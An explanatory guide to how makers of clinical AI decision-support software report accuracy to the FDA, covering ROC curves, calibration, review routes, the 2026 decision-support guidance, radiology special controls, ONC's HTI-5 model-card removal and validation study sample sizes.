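# Reporting the performance of clinical AI decision-support software to the FDA: ROC curves, operating points and calibration

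## What ROC curves and calibration measure, and how the FDA reviews software

Clinical decision-support software takes information about a patient and gives a clinician something to act on, such as a mark on a scan, an alert or a probability of disease. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which developers train a model on data from past patients and the model makes predictions about new ones. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of this software as medical devices. The company that submits a device to the agency, called the sponsor, usually has to show how accurate the device is.

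Accuracy here covers two properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Discrimination is how well a model's scores separate patients who have a condition from patients who don't, and it is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the condition occurs.

A hypothetical hospital tool can illustrate ROC curves and calibration. It reads a routine electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for a weakened heart muscle. Patients with high scores then get a heart ultrasound, which costs more and takes longer but establishes whether the muscle is weakened.

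### Right and wrong answers at one threshold

Grading the tool requires a reference standard, the best available method of deciding whether a patient has the condition. For the ECG tool, it would be the ultrasound scan, read by cardiologists who haven't seen the tool's score. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) allows a reference standard to combine several tests and clinical follow-up, as long as the rule for combining them is part of the standard. The reference standard may not take the new test's own result into account.

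The FDA advises sponsors to consult the agency before starting a study if doctors don't agree on a reference standard or the accepted one is known to be wrong sometimes. If a sponsor can compare a new test only with another imperfect test, the FDA recommends calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" rather than sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

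A threshold converts the ECG tool's score into a yes or a no. For example, a score of 50 or above might count as positive. The operating point is the threshold a hospital uses, together with the software's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

The tool and the reference standard each give a yes or no for every patient, so each patient falls into one cell of a two-by-two table. The counts below come from a worked example in the 2007 FDA guidance. That example doesn't specify a disease, and its counts serve here as hypothetical results for the ECG tool at a threshold of 50.

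| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Tool negative | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool classifies as positive, here 44 of 51, or 86.3%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool classifies as negative, here 168 of 169, or 99.4%. Both are estimates from a sample, so the FDA recommends reporting a 95% confidence interval with each. The interval for sensitivity is wide, from 74.3% to 93.2%, because only 51 patients had the condition. The interval for specificity runs from 96.7% to 99.9%.

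A clinician looking at a flagged patient needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, here 44 of 45, or 97.8%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, here 168 of 175, or 96.0%.

Predictive values depend on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the condition. Prevalence in the table is 23.2%. If the hospital starts using the tool on a broader group, with four times as many healthy patients for each ill one as before, and sensitivity and specificity don't change, prevalence drops to 7.0%. False positives rise from 1 to 4 for the same 44 true positives, and the PPV falls to 91.7%. The fall is small only because the specificity in this example is so high. With a specificity of 90%, the same change in prevalence would lower the PPV from about 72%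 to about 39%, and most flags would be false alarms.

*STARD 2015*, a widely used checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, warns that sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a test. The rates of false positives and false negatives vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. For example, an ECG tool that easily distinguishes severe heart failure from perfect health may be less accurate for borderline patients, and a study that left those patients out would overstate the tool's accuracy.

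### From one threshold to the whole ROC curve

The threshold doesn't have to be 50. Suppose that at a threshold of 30 the tool catches 48 of the 51 ill patients but also flags 20 of the 169 healthy ones. Sensitivity rises to 94.1% and specificity drops to 88.2%. Whether that is a good trade can't be determined from statistics alone, because it depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary ultrasound scan.

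The ROC curve shows these trade-offs across all thresholds, with one point for each. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against 1 minus specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the tool wrongly flags, on the horizontal axis. For the ECG tool, the threshold of 50 gives the point (0.006, 0.863), and the threshold of 30 gives (0.118, 0.941). The curve begins in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the tool flags nobody, and ends in the top right, where it flags everybody. A tool that cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones flags both at the same rate, so its curve follows the diagonal between those corners.

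The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. The 220 patients form 8,619 such pairs (51 times 169), so an AUC of 0.95 would mean the tool ranks the ill patient higher in roughly 8,190 of them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

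The AUC summarizes a tool's performance across every threshold, including many that no hospital would use, so it doesn't measure how many patients the tool will miss at the threshold in use. Two tools with identical AUCs can differ a good deal in how many patients they miss at that threshold. A sponsor therefore needs to report the operating point as well as the curve.

### Calibration, which the ROC curve cannot show

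The ROC curve depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so any set of scores that keeps the same order gives the same curve. The values themselves start to matter if the ECG tool's screen changes from "score 30" to "30% risk", because a clinician will then read the number as the patient's probability of having a weakened heart. The tool is well calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 have a weakened heart.

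Halving every risk estimate from a well-calibrated version of the tool would not change the ranking of patients, so the ROC curve and the AUC would stay the same. But a doctor who orders an ultrasound scan for anyone with an estimated risk of 20% or more would no longer order one for patients whose true risk is between 20% and 40%.

The opposite failure is also possible. A program that gave each of the 220 patients a risk of 23.2% would be right on average, since 23.2% of them have the condition. But its AUC would be 0.5, and it wouldn't help clinicians decide whom to scan.

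Calibration can also worsen when the software is used in a new setting. A model trained where 23% of patients had the condition will probably overestimate risk where 7% do, even if it still ranks patients well.

A score that isn't presented as a probability doesn't raise this problem, so the right measures depend on what the software shows. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for developers, lists sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios (how much a result shifts the odds of disease) for a yes-or-no result. For a continuous risk score, it lists the ROC curve, the calibration plot (which compares predicted risk with observed frequency) and decision curve analysis (which weighs correct flags against false alarms over a range of thresholds).

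The 2007 FDA guidance is narrower and deals with tests whose final result is positive or negative. When that result is based on a number, the guidance recommends reporting the range of values, histograms by condition status and ROC plots, but it doesn't list calibration plots. The FDA's general advice on ROC curves has therefore been final for almost twenty years, while its advice to consider a calibration plot for AI risk scores is still in draft. The practical effect of this difference depends on how the FDA reaches its decisions and which of its documents are binding.

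### Three routes to market

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. A device's class and whether a similar device is already on the market largely determine which kind of submission the sponsor makes. The same ROC curve serves a somewhat different purpose in each kind of submission.

Most moderate-risk devices go through premarket notification, or 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The sponsor compares its device with one already legally on the market, called the predicate, and the FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent. They must have the same intended use. Any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the evidence must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If another company already sells software that screens ECGs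 for weakened hearts, the maker of the imagined tool could use that software as the predicate and would have to show that its own tool is at least as safe and effective. In the 2025 draft, the FDA confirms that an AI-enabled device can be substantially equivalent to one without AI if it meets the same conditions.

If there is no predicate but the risk is low or moderate, the sponsor can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify a new type of device. The reviewers identify the risks (a missed case, a false alarm, a clinician who misreads the output) and decide whether controls can keep them acceptable. If the FDA grants the request, it writes a regulation for the new type, usually with special controls, which are binding requirements for that type alone. Later products can then use the device as their predicate, so the first ECG tool classified through this route would strongly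 influence what its competitors have to prove.

Class III devices go through premarket approval (PMA), in which the sponsor cannot rely on equivalence to a predicate device. The FDA decides whether the scientific evidence for the device itself gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for its intended use, weighing probable benefits against probable harms.

The FDA can change the review route for a type of device. In January 2020 it moved a group of image analyzers, including software that marks possible cancers on mammograms and possible nodules on chest X-rays, from class III to class II. The change opened the 510(k) route to them and made them subject to special controls.

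### Which documents bind a sponsor

The statute ranks highest. Congress defined medical devices and set out their routes to market in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and in 2016 it removed some decision-support software from that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. Regulations, which the FDA writes under the statute's authority, come next and have the force of law. They appear in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR). They include special controls and the procedures for the three routes to market, which are in 21 CFR 807.81 to 807.100 for the 510(k), 860.200 to 860.260 for De Novo and part 814 for the PMA.

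A final guidance describes how the FDA currently thinks a sponsor can meet the law, and a draft guidance is a proposed version. Neither creates legal duties. The FDA states in its guidance documents that "should" means something is suggested or recommended, but not required. A sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and the regulations.

The special controls for image analyzers, in 21 CFR 892.2070(b), require a sponsor to submit test results demonstrating that the device improves the performance of the clinicians who read the images. The assessment must use appropriate measures of diagnostic accuracy, and the test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups to give estimates and confidence intervals for each. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a final guidance, recommends ways of designing such a study and prints the binding requirements in italics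 to distinguish them from its advice. A sponsor can propose a different design but must still show that the device improves clinicians' performance.

Treating every "should" in a guidance as law leads to work that the FDA never demanded, but treating the whole document as optional is also a mistake. A guidance also restates requirements from the regulations, usually with "must" and a citation, and these are binding because the regulations are. Recommendations in a final guidance matter in practice too, since a sponsor who departs from one will probably have to explain why the alternative is good enough. The FDA encourages sponsors to raise such plans early through its formal feedback process, the Q-Submission Program.

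Four guidance documents matter most for reporting performance:

- The 2007 statistical guidance covers diagnostic tests with a positive or negative result, in 510(k) and PMA submissions. It remains the FDA's basic text on sensitivity, specificity and their confidence intervals, though it leaves out numerical and graded results and assumes one sample per patient.
- The 2022 guidance covers computer-assisted detection in radiology, meaning software that draws a clinician's attention to parts of an image. It does not cover software that offers a diagnosis or puts urgent cases at the front of the queue.
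- The January 2025 draft covers AI-enabled devices of all kinds, from the data that developers use for training to the monitoring of performance after release.
- FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance, explains which decision-support functions fall outside the legal definition of a device. The current text is the one that the FDA (2026) issued on January 29, replacing a version from January 6. The imagined tool would not escape regulation this way, because it analyzes an ECG signal.

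### Where the January 2025 draft stands

Of the four, the draft is the most detailed on AI but has the least authority. The FDA issued it on January 7, 2025, with "Draft – Not for Implementation" at the top of each page. In the accompanying Federal Register notice, the FDA asked for comments by April 7, 2025, so that it could consider them before starting the final version.

Each year the FDA's device center publishes an A-list of guidances it means to issue and a B-list of those it will issue as resources permit, according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. The final version of the AI draft guidance was on the B-list for fiscal 2026, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. On October 2, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the draft had become one of the FDA's top priorities for fiscal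 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027.

The FDA intends to publish the guidances on its A-list, but it has missed such targets before. Taylor notes that one of the seven final guidances on the fiscal 2027 priority lists was carried over from the year before. When the fiscal 2026 lists came out, MedTech Dive reported that the agency had abandoned four documents from the previous A-list. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no final version of the AI guidance. Anyone preparing a submission should check the FDA's page, since the final version could appear at any point in the fiscal year and may differ from the draft.

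Until then, a sponsor should cite the document as a draft and shouldn't describe anything in it as an FDA requirement unless a statute or regulation also requires it. Sponsors should still take the draft into account. The FDA based its recommendations partly on its experience of reviewing AI-enabled devices, so they probably give a fair idea of the questions reviewers already ask.

The FDA is handling generative AI separately. In August, it published a discussion paper seeking comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before marketing and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026). A draft guidance on the subject is also among its priorities for fiscal 2027.

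## Finding out which reporting rules apply

A developer needs to know which rules cover its software before it decides which statistics to report. If the software meets the definition of a device, the FDA can review the evidence, and a regulation for that type of device may specify part of what the developer has to show. If it doesn't, the FDA doesn't review its accuracy. The developer then mostly decides what to publish, and the federal rules that limit this freedom are becoming looser.

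### The four criteria for software that is not a device

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA explains in its January 2026 guidance how it reads the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals, such as an ECG machine.
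2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

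The criteria apply to each software function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. A function that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third criterion, even if it is simple.

### Images, signals and repeated measurements

In many cases, the type of input data determines whether software is a device. Software that reads a CT scan is a device, but software that reads only the radiologist's report of the scan may not be. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, whereas readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. A program that used only a cardiologist's written note of an abnormal rhythm would meet the first criterion, which the imagined ECG tool fails.

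Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA's examples of patterns include hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen, five consecutive intervals between heartbeats, and a day's series of tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Routine vital signs from separate clinic visits generally don't form a pattern. One of the FDA's examples of non-device software is a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling but gives no cutoff. A developer whose data fall between these examples should ask the agency.

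Suppose the maker of the ECG tool also builds a calculator that estimates a patient's chance of heart failure within five years from age, blood pressure, smoking history and one blood test. These inputs don't by themselves make the calculator a medical device, as long as well-understood and accepted sources support their relevance to the patient's care. Whether it is a device therefore depends on the output the clinician sees and the quality of the explanation provided with it.

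### Risk scores and single recommendations

Under the previous version of the guidance, from 2022, the calculator would have been a device. The FDA treated a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease as a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, and such an output failed the third criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes the sentence that classified risk scores this way and describes it as controversial.

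The 2022 guidance also required software to offer a list of options rather than a single option. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics often objected that developers had to invent alternatives even when clinical guidelines favored one option.

In the 2026 guidance, the FDA dropped the sentence on risk scores. It also announced that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. Lawyers call this kind of policy enforcement discretion. The FDA illustrates it with pairs of similar products, several of which predict risk:

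| The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours, or adds genetic data with no established relevance |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, from clinical characteristics and published evidence | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |
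| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The five-year heart failure calculator resembles the cardiovascular example in the left column, so the FDA would probably not regulate it. But the FDA considers a program to be a device if it predicts hospitalization for heart failure from readings such as daily heart rate and blood oxygen, because it gives a specific output and supports time-critical decisions.

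Enforcement discretion also gives a developer less security than the statutory exclusion does. FDA Law Blog explains that single-output software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The blog questions why the agency didn't widen its reading of the criterion instead. The outcome for developers is the same now, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion later. *FDA loosens the reins*, from the law firm McDermott, blurs this distinction by describing such software as exempt from the definition of a device. A developer that relies on the policy would be safer assuming that its product is a device that the FDA currently does not regulate.

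The condition is vague. The National Law Review noted that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one. The condition fits risk scores especially badly because a 12% risk of heart failure isn't a choice among treatments. The FDA's examples show that some risk scores benefit from the policy, but they don't give a rule for the others.

Law firms have generally described the revision as modest. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that many existing policies remain and that the change isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental. But FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

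The industry's complaint about the 2022 text was fair where the evidence supports one treatment, since adding weaker options to a list doesn't help a doctor. But the relaxation has a drawback, because a clinician who sees one recommendation has fewer alternatives to weigh it against. In the same guidance, the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on an automated suggestion. No FDA reviewer has checked how often these products' recommendations are right, so the policy depends heavily on the clinician being able to examine the basis for the output.

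### Urgent decisions

Software that uses only ordinary medical records can still be a device if it supports urgent decisions. The FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that automation bias gets worse when someone has to act quickly.

Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. Software that uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke center is also a device.

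In 2022, the FDA counted urgency against software under the third criterion as well. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of that language in January 2026 but left it in at least one place. On January 29, the FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions and called the change a minor correction. These edits make little practical difference because urgent software still fails the fourth criterion, and the FDA still cites both criteria together in many of its examples of urgent software. The enforcement policy on single recommendations doesn't cover such software either, since it applies only to software that otherwise meets all the criteria.

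### What clinicians need to know about validation

The statute requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't list the information they need. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended users and patients, as well as the required inputs and how to obtain them. It also recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

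On validation, the FDA recommends giving clinicians three kinds of information:

- the general method, such as expert opinion, statistical modeling or machine learning
- the data behind the algorithm, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether those patients resemble their own and whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate
- the results of clinical studies that validated the algorithm, including any groups of patients in whom its performance is untested or highly variable

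For each patient, the software should also show relevant details and any missing or unexpected input data. The FDA warns against overloading users and suggests putting the information that matters most for the decision first. Some developers may need usability tests to check whether clinicians can follow the explanation.

This part of the guidance doesn't mention ROC curves, AUCs or calibration plots, and a developer could satisfy it with a few well-chosen figures. The heart failure calculator presents its output as a probability, so clinicians would probably learn more from how many patients with a predicted risk of about 20% went on to develop heart failure than from an AUC alone.

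One of the FDA's examples shows that providing a performance summary isn't enough to keep software from being considered a device. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the mammogram report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. The decision isn't urgent, and the labeling identifies the intended users and patients. The FDA still considers it a device, for three reasons. Clinicians can't tell which inputs it uses. They don't get details about the independence of the development and validation datasets, such as how cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. And they can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

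Incomplete reporting can therefore change a product's legal status. If the developer in this example disclosed the missing information, the same algorithm might fall outside the FDA's authority.

### Special controls for radiology software

Once a developer knows that its software is a device, it has to find the regulation for that type. Each regulation starts by identifying the devices it covers and then gives their class and any special controls. The electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) contains four for radiology software that helps clinicians find or assess disease, all in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*. They require different evidence ("readers" are the clinicians who interpret the images):

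| Regulation | What the software does | What the sponsor has to show | Accuracy measures given as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 892.2060 | Helps characterize lesions as suspicious for cancer | Readers do better with the software; standalone results | ROC plot, sensitivity, specificity, predictive value, diagnostic likelihood ratio |
| 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks or highlights parts of an image that may be abnormal | Readers do better with the software; testing also characterizes standalone performance | The same five |
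| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive scan needs review | Triage is effective, for example because clinicians review urgent scans sooner; standalone results | None |
| 21 CFR 892.2090 | Detects, locates and characterizes fractures, lesions or other findings | Readers do better with the software; standalone accuracy, including accuracy of location if the software shows one | ROC plot, sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive values, diagnostic likelihood ratio |

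A small change to a product can move it to another row. Triage software under 892.2080 may not direct users to a specific location in the image. If a developer adds an outline around a suspected brain bleed to its alert, that regulation no longer applies, and the developer may need to show that readers perform better with the software. Software under 892.2070 may draw attention to an abnormality but may not recommend a diagnosis or put urgent cases first. Section 892.2060 covers only lesions suspicious for cancer, so software that finds and characterizes fractures belongs under 892.2090.

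The triage regulation differs most from the others because triage software is meant to save time. A program with excellent sensitivity could still save no time in a hospital where radiologists already read every scan within minutes. Accuracy still matters because false alarms push other patients back in the queue. The labeling must therefore report the diagnostic accuracy of the algorithms behind the alerts and the statistical uncertainty of the results.

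Section 892.2090, which the FDA published in June 2025, is the most specific about study design. The test set must represent typical patients, and the sponsor may enrich it only to include enough cases from important subgroups. The readers must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. A sponsor therefore couldn't test software for emergency doctors with only specialist radiologists as readers. The two older regulations that also require better reader performance, 892.2060 and 892.2070, don't contain these limits on enrichment or reader choice.

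None of the four regulations mentions calibration. If software under 892.2060 displays a probability of cancer, that regulation does not explicitly require the sponsor to submit a calibration plot. FDA reviewers may still ask for one, given the agency's 2025 draft guidance.

The ECG tool doesn't belong in any of these rows, because part 892 covers radiology devices. Its maker would start with part 870, which covers cardiovascular devices. If no existing type matched, the maker would probably need the De Novo route.

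### Why naming the ROC plot doesn't make it compulsory

Sections 892.2060, 892.2070 and 892.2090 all mention a "receiver operator characteristic plot", their term for an ROC curve, but they don't require one. They say the performance assessment "must be based on appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures", and the plot is one of the examples listed in parentheses after "e.g." The examples show what the FDA has in mind, but a sponsor can use only some of them, or other measures altogether, as long as the measures are appropriate.

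Some FDA regulations require specific performance measures rather than listing them as examples after "e.g." Section 892.1001 covers software that measures iron in the liver to guide treatment with the drug deferasirox. The software's labeling must specify the sensitivity and specificity of the measurements. Under section 892.2090, software that shows where an abnormality is must be tested for how accurately it does so.

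The examples change with the software's output. In June 2026, the FDA published a newer regulation, section 892.2055, for machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images and can change after release under a plan agreed in advance. Its examples include error metrics, measures of how well two outlines overlap, and Bland-Altman plots, which show how far two methods of measurement disagree. They also include sensitivity, specificity and predictive value, but not the ROC plot. If software reports the volume of a heart chamber, users mainly need to know how far the reported volume is from the true volume.

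Some software gives only a yes or a no, with no underlying score whose threshold the sponsor can vary. Its standalone results form a single point on an ROC plot, and sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals may be the appropriate measures. But if the software produces the yes or no by applying a threshold to a score, a reviewer will probably want to see how accuracy changes with the threshold. A sponsor who omits the ROC plot for such software should explain in the submission why the remaining measures are adequate.

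### Federal reporting rules for software that isn't a device

A second set of federal rules still requires developers to disclose how well some predictive software performs, but that requirement is about to end. The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs.

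Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This set of attributes, often called a "model card", includes the tool's developer and funder, intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation by the developer, and performance. The rule also requires developers to apply risk management to these tools.

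The rule covers tools such as sepsis alerts, which the FDA regards as devices, and hospital readmission scores, some of which may not be devices. It is the main federal requirement to disclose the performance of software outside the FDA's authority.

ONC has proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements from its certification program. The change is one of seven revisions to certification criteria in the proposed rule, which would also remove 34 of the program's 60 criteria, according to ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition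 label.

The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. That is a smaller cut than originally planned, but Nonalgorithmic and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, both report that the rule still eliminates the model card.

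The requirement hasn't expired yet. Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its publication on October 28, and a few parts follow on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that ONC planned to change the decision-support criterion on the date the final rule took effect. If ONC kept that timing, developers of certified software have to supply the source attributes until late December.

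ONC's argument about clinical utility is weaker than it sounds because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it. Researchers had little time to find out whether clinicians used the information or chose better tools because of it. The comparison with a nutrition label suggests that hospitals can use the cards to compare products before buying one, which a study of clinicians might miss, but it doesn't prove that the cards worked.

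After the change, the strongest federal reason to report the performance of non-device software will be the fourth criterion in the device statute. If a developer stops explaining its validation because the model card is no longer required, clinicians may be unable to review the basis for the software's recommendations, and the FDA could then treat the software as a device. For now, ONC requires developers to provide specific attributes, while the FDA doesn't routinely examine software whose developer has concluded that it isn't a device. Hospitals that want the old list of attributes can still ask for it in their purchasing contracts, and a developer that has already compiled the list would lose little by continuing to publish it.

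### Software that writes text

Generative AI, the subject of the FDA's August discussion paper, fits these rules poorly, because much of it produces sentences instead of a score.

A developer first has to determine whether its text-writing software is a device. The FDA's decision-support guidance includes a similar example, software that drafts a report summary from a radiologist's findings. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against this software, even if the draft includes a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, provided a clinician reviews, revises and finalizes it. The FDA would regulate the same software if it analyzed the image itself, or if the recommendation drew on information that nobody could verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. The second condition could apply to a general-purpose language model, since its developer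 often can't trace a recommendation to particular sources.

If the software is a device, the sponsor has to sort its text output into categories that can be counted. Suppose a version of the ECG tool writes a paragraph about each of the 220 patients instead of giving a score. Experts who don't know the ultrasound results could label each paragraph as positive or negative for weakened heart muscle. If their labels gave the same counts as the earlier two-by-two table, sensitivity would again be 86.3% and specificity 99.4%. The ROC plot would have only that one point, because there is no threshold to vary.

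The sponsor could get a few more points on the ROC curve by having the software choose from a fixed, ordered set of phrases, such as "definite", "probable", "possible" and "no sign". It could also have the model output a probability. The ROC curve would then describe that probability rather than the paragraph the clinician reads, so the sponsor would need to check that the two agree. If the clinician also sees the probability, its calibration would need to be checked too.

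Even a full ROC curve would miss some important errors in generated text. A paragraph that is right about the heart muscle but wrong about the patient's medication would still appear as correct in the two-by-two table. Generative models can also produce different answers to the same input. A sponsor would therefore do well to run each case several times, report how often the conclusion changes, and count serious factual errors separately from diagnostic accuracy.

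## Planning a validation study whose results the FDA can rely on

If the maker of the ECG tool has an archive of recordings with matching ultrasound scans, it can calculate the tool's sensitivity in an afternoon. If the result is disappointing, the maker can exclude a hospital with noisy recordings, move the threshold or change the definition of a weakened heart muscle, and then calculate again. Each change may be reasonable, but a maker that keeps whichever analysis looks best will probably overstate the tool's accuracy. If an inadequate tool has a 2.5% chance of passing each analysis by luck, its chance of passing at least one of ten independent analyses is about 22%.

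The sponsor therefore has to settle the method before it sees any results. In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends this for archived data as well as for newly recruited patients. Part of this is binding for the image analyzers under 21 CFR 892.2070, because that regulation requires a detailed description of the "pre-specified performance testing methods and dataset(s)", as the FDA notes in its 2022 guidance.

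### What to fix before opening the test data

Six things need to be in writing, with a date and a version number:

- **Protocol:** which patients the study includes, how it collects their data, how it establishes the reference standard, and which version of the software it tests.
- **Statistical analysis plan:** the methods, the treatment of missing or unclear results, and the alternative methods if the assumptions behind the first ones fail.
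- **Primary endpoint:** the measure that decides whether the study succeeds, such as sensitivity at a threshold of 50.
- **Success criterion:** the value that the endpoint has to reach, with a clinical reason for it.
- **Sample size:** the number of patients with and without the condition, and the calculation behind it.
- **Subgroup plan:** the groups for which the sponsor will report separate results, and any claims it wants to make about them.

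The protocol also has to keep the cardiologists who read the ultrasound scans from seeing the ECG tool's score, and anyone interpreting the score from seeing the ultrasound result. It has to keep the developers from seeing any of the test data while they are building the model.

The FDA's draft asks sponsors to explain changes to the study protocol, separate minor changes from major ones, and justify any test they repeated. If the developer fixes a bug after the study, the submission should describe how the released version differs from the tested one and how the difference could affect safety and effectiveness.

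The FDA recommends that sponsors of detection software ask the agency to review the protocol before the study starts. This is also a good idea for other sponsors, because gathering more data after the main study has finished can be difficult.

### The success criterion and the number of patients

Suppose the ECG tool's maker sets a goal of 80% sensitivity. In the earlier two-by-two table, the tool detected 44 of 51 patients with a weakened heart, or 86.3%. This estimate is above the goal, but its 95% confidence interval starts at 74.3%, so the data are compatible with a true sensitivity well below 80%.

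The FDA's 2025 draft describes comparing the confidence limit with a goal set in advance. For sensitivity, the lower limit would have to be above 80%. The draft calls conclusions based on the point estimate alone "not generally acceptable in the primary analysis". With a two-sided 95% interval, a tool whose true sensitivity was exactly 80% would pass in only about one study in 40.

The draft doesn't give a standard performance goal, so the sponsor has to justify its own, for example from the literature or earlier studies. The draft also calls for a comparator tested on the same patients, which could be a clinician, another validated device or standard care. Using a competitor's published sensitivity as the goal is a weak substitute for this comparison, since the competitor may have tested easier patients. A sponsor would do well to ask the agency early how a fixed goal and a comparator should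 fit together in its study.

The number of patients with the condition depends on the goal (p₀), the sensitivity that the sponsor expects (p₁) and the power, which is the chance that the study will succeed if the expectation is right. A common approximation is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90% power. With a goal of 80%, an expected sensitivity of 86% and 80% power, the calculation is:

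n = [1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.347]² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 322

The study needs 322 patients with a weakened heart, and the tool has to detect at least 272 of them (84.5%) for the lower confidence limit on its sensitivity to exceed 80%. With only 51 such patients, the same tool would have about a 14% chance of passing.

An optimistic estimate of sensitivity can make the study much too small. If the sponsor expects a sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives 108 patients instead of 322. But if the true figure is 86%, a study of 108 patients has only about one chance in three of succeeding. Basing p₁ on a small pilot study is therefore risky, particularly if the developers also used the pilot data to adjust the model.

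The same formula works for specificity, using patients who don't have the condition. If the sponsor has to meet both goals and has 80% power for each, the chance of meeting both is about 64%. Raising the power to 90% for each increases that chance to about 81%, but requires 420 patients with the condition. If the sponsor wants to claim success when *either* goal is met, the analysis plan needs a correction for multiple tests, because two attempts make a pass by chance more likely.

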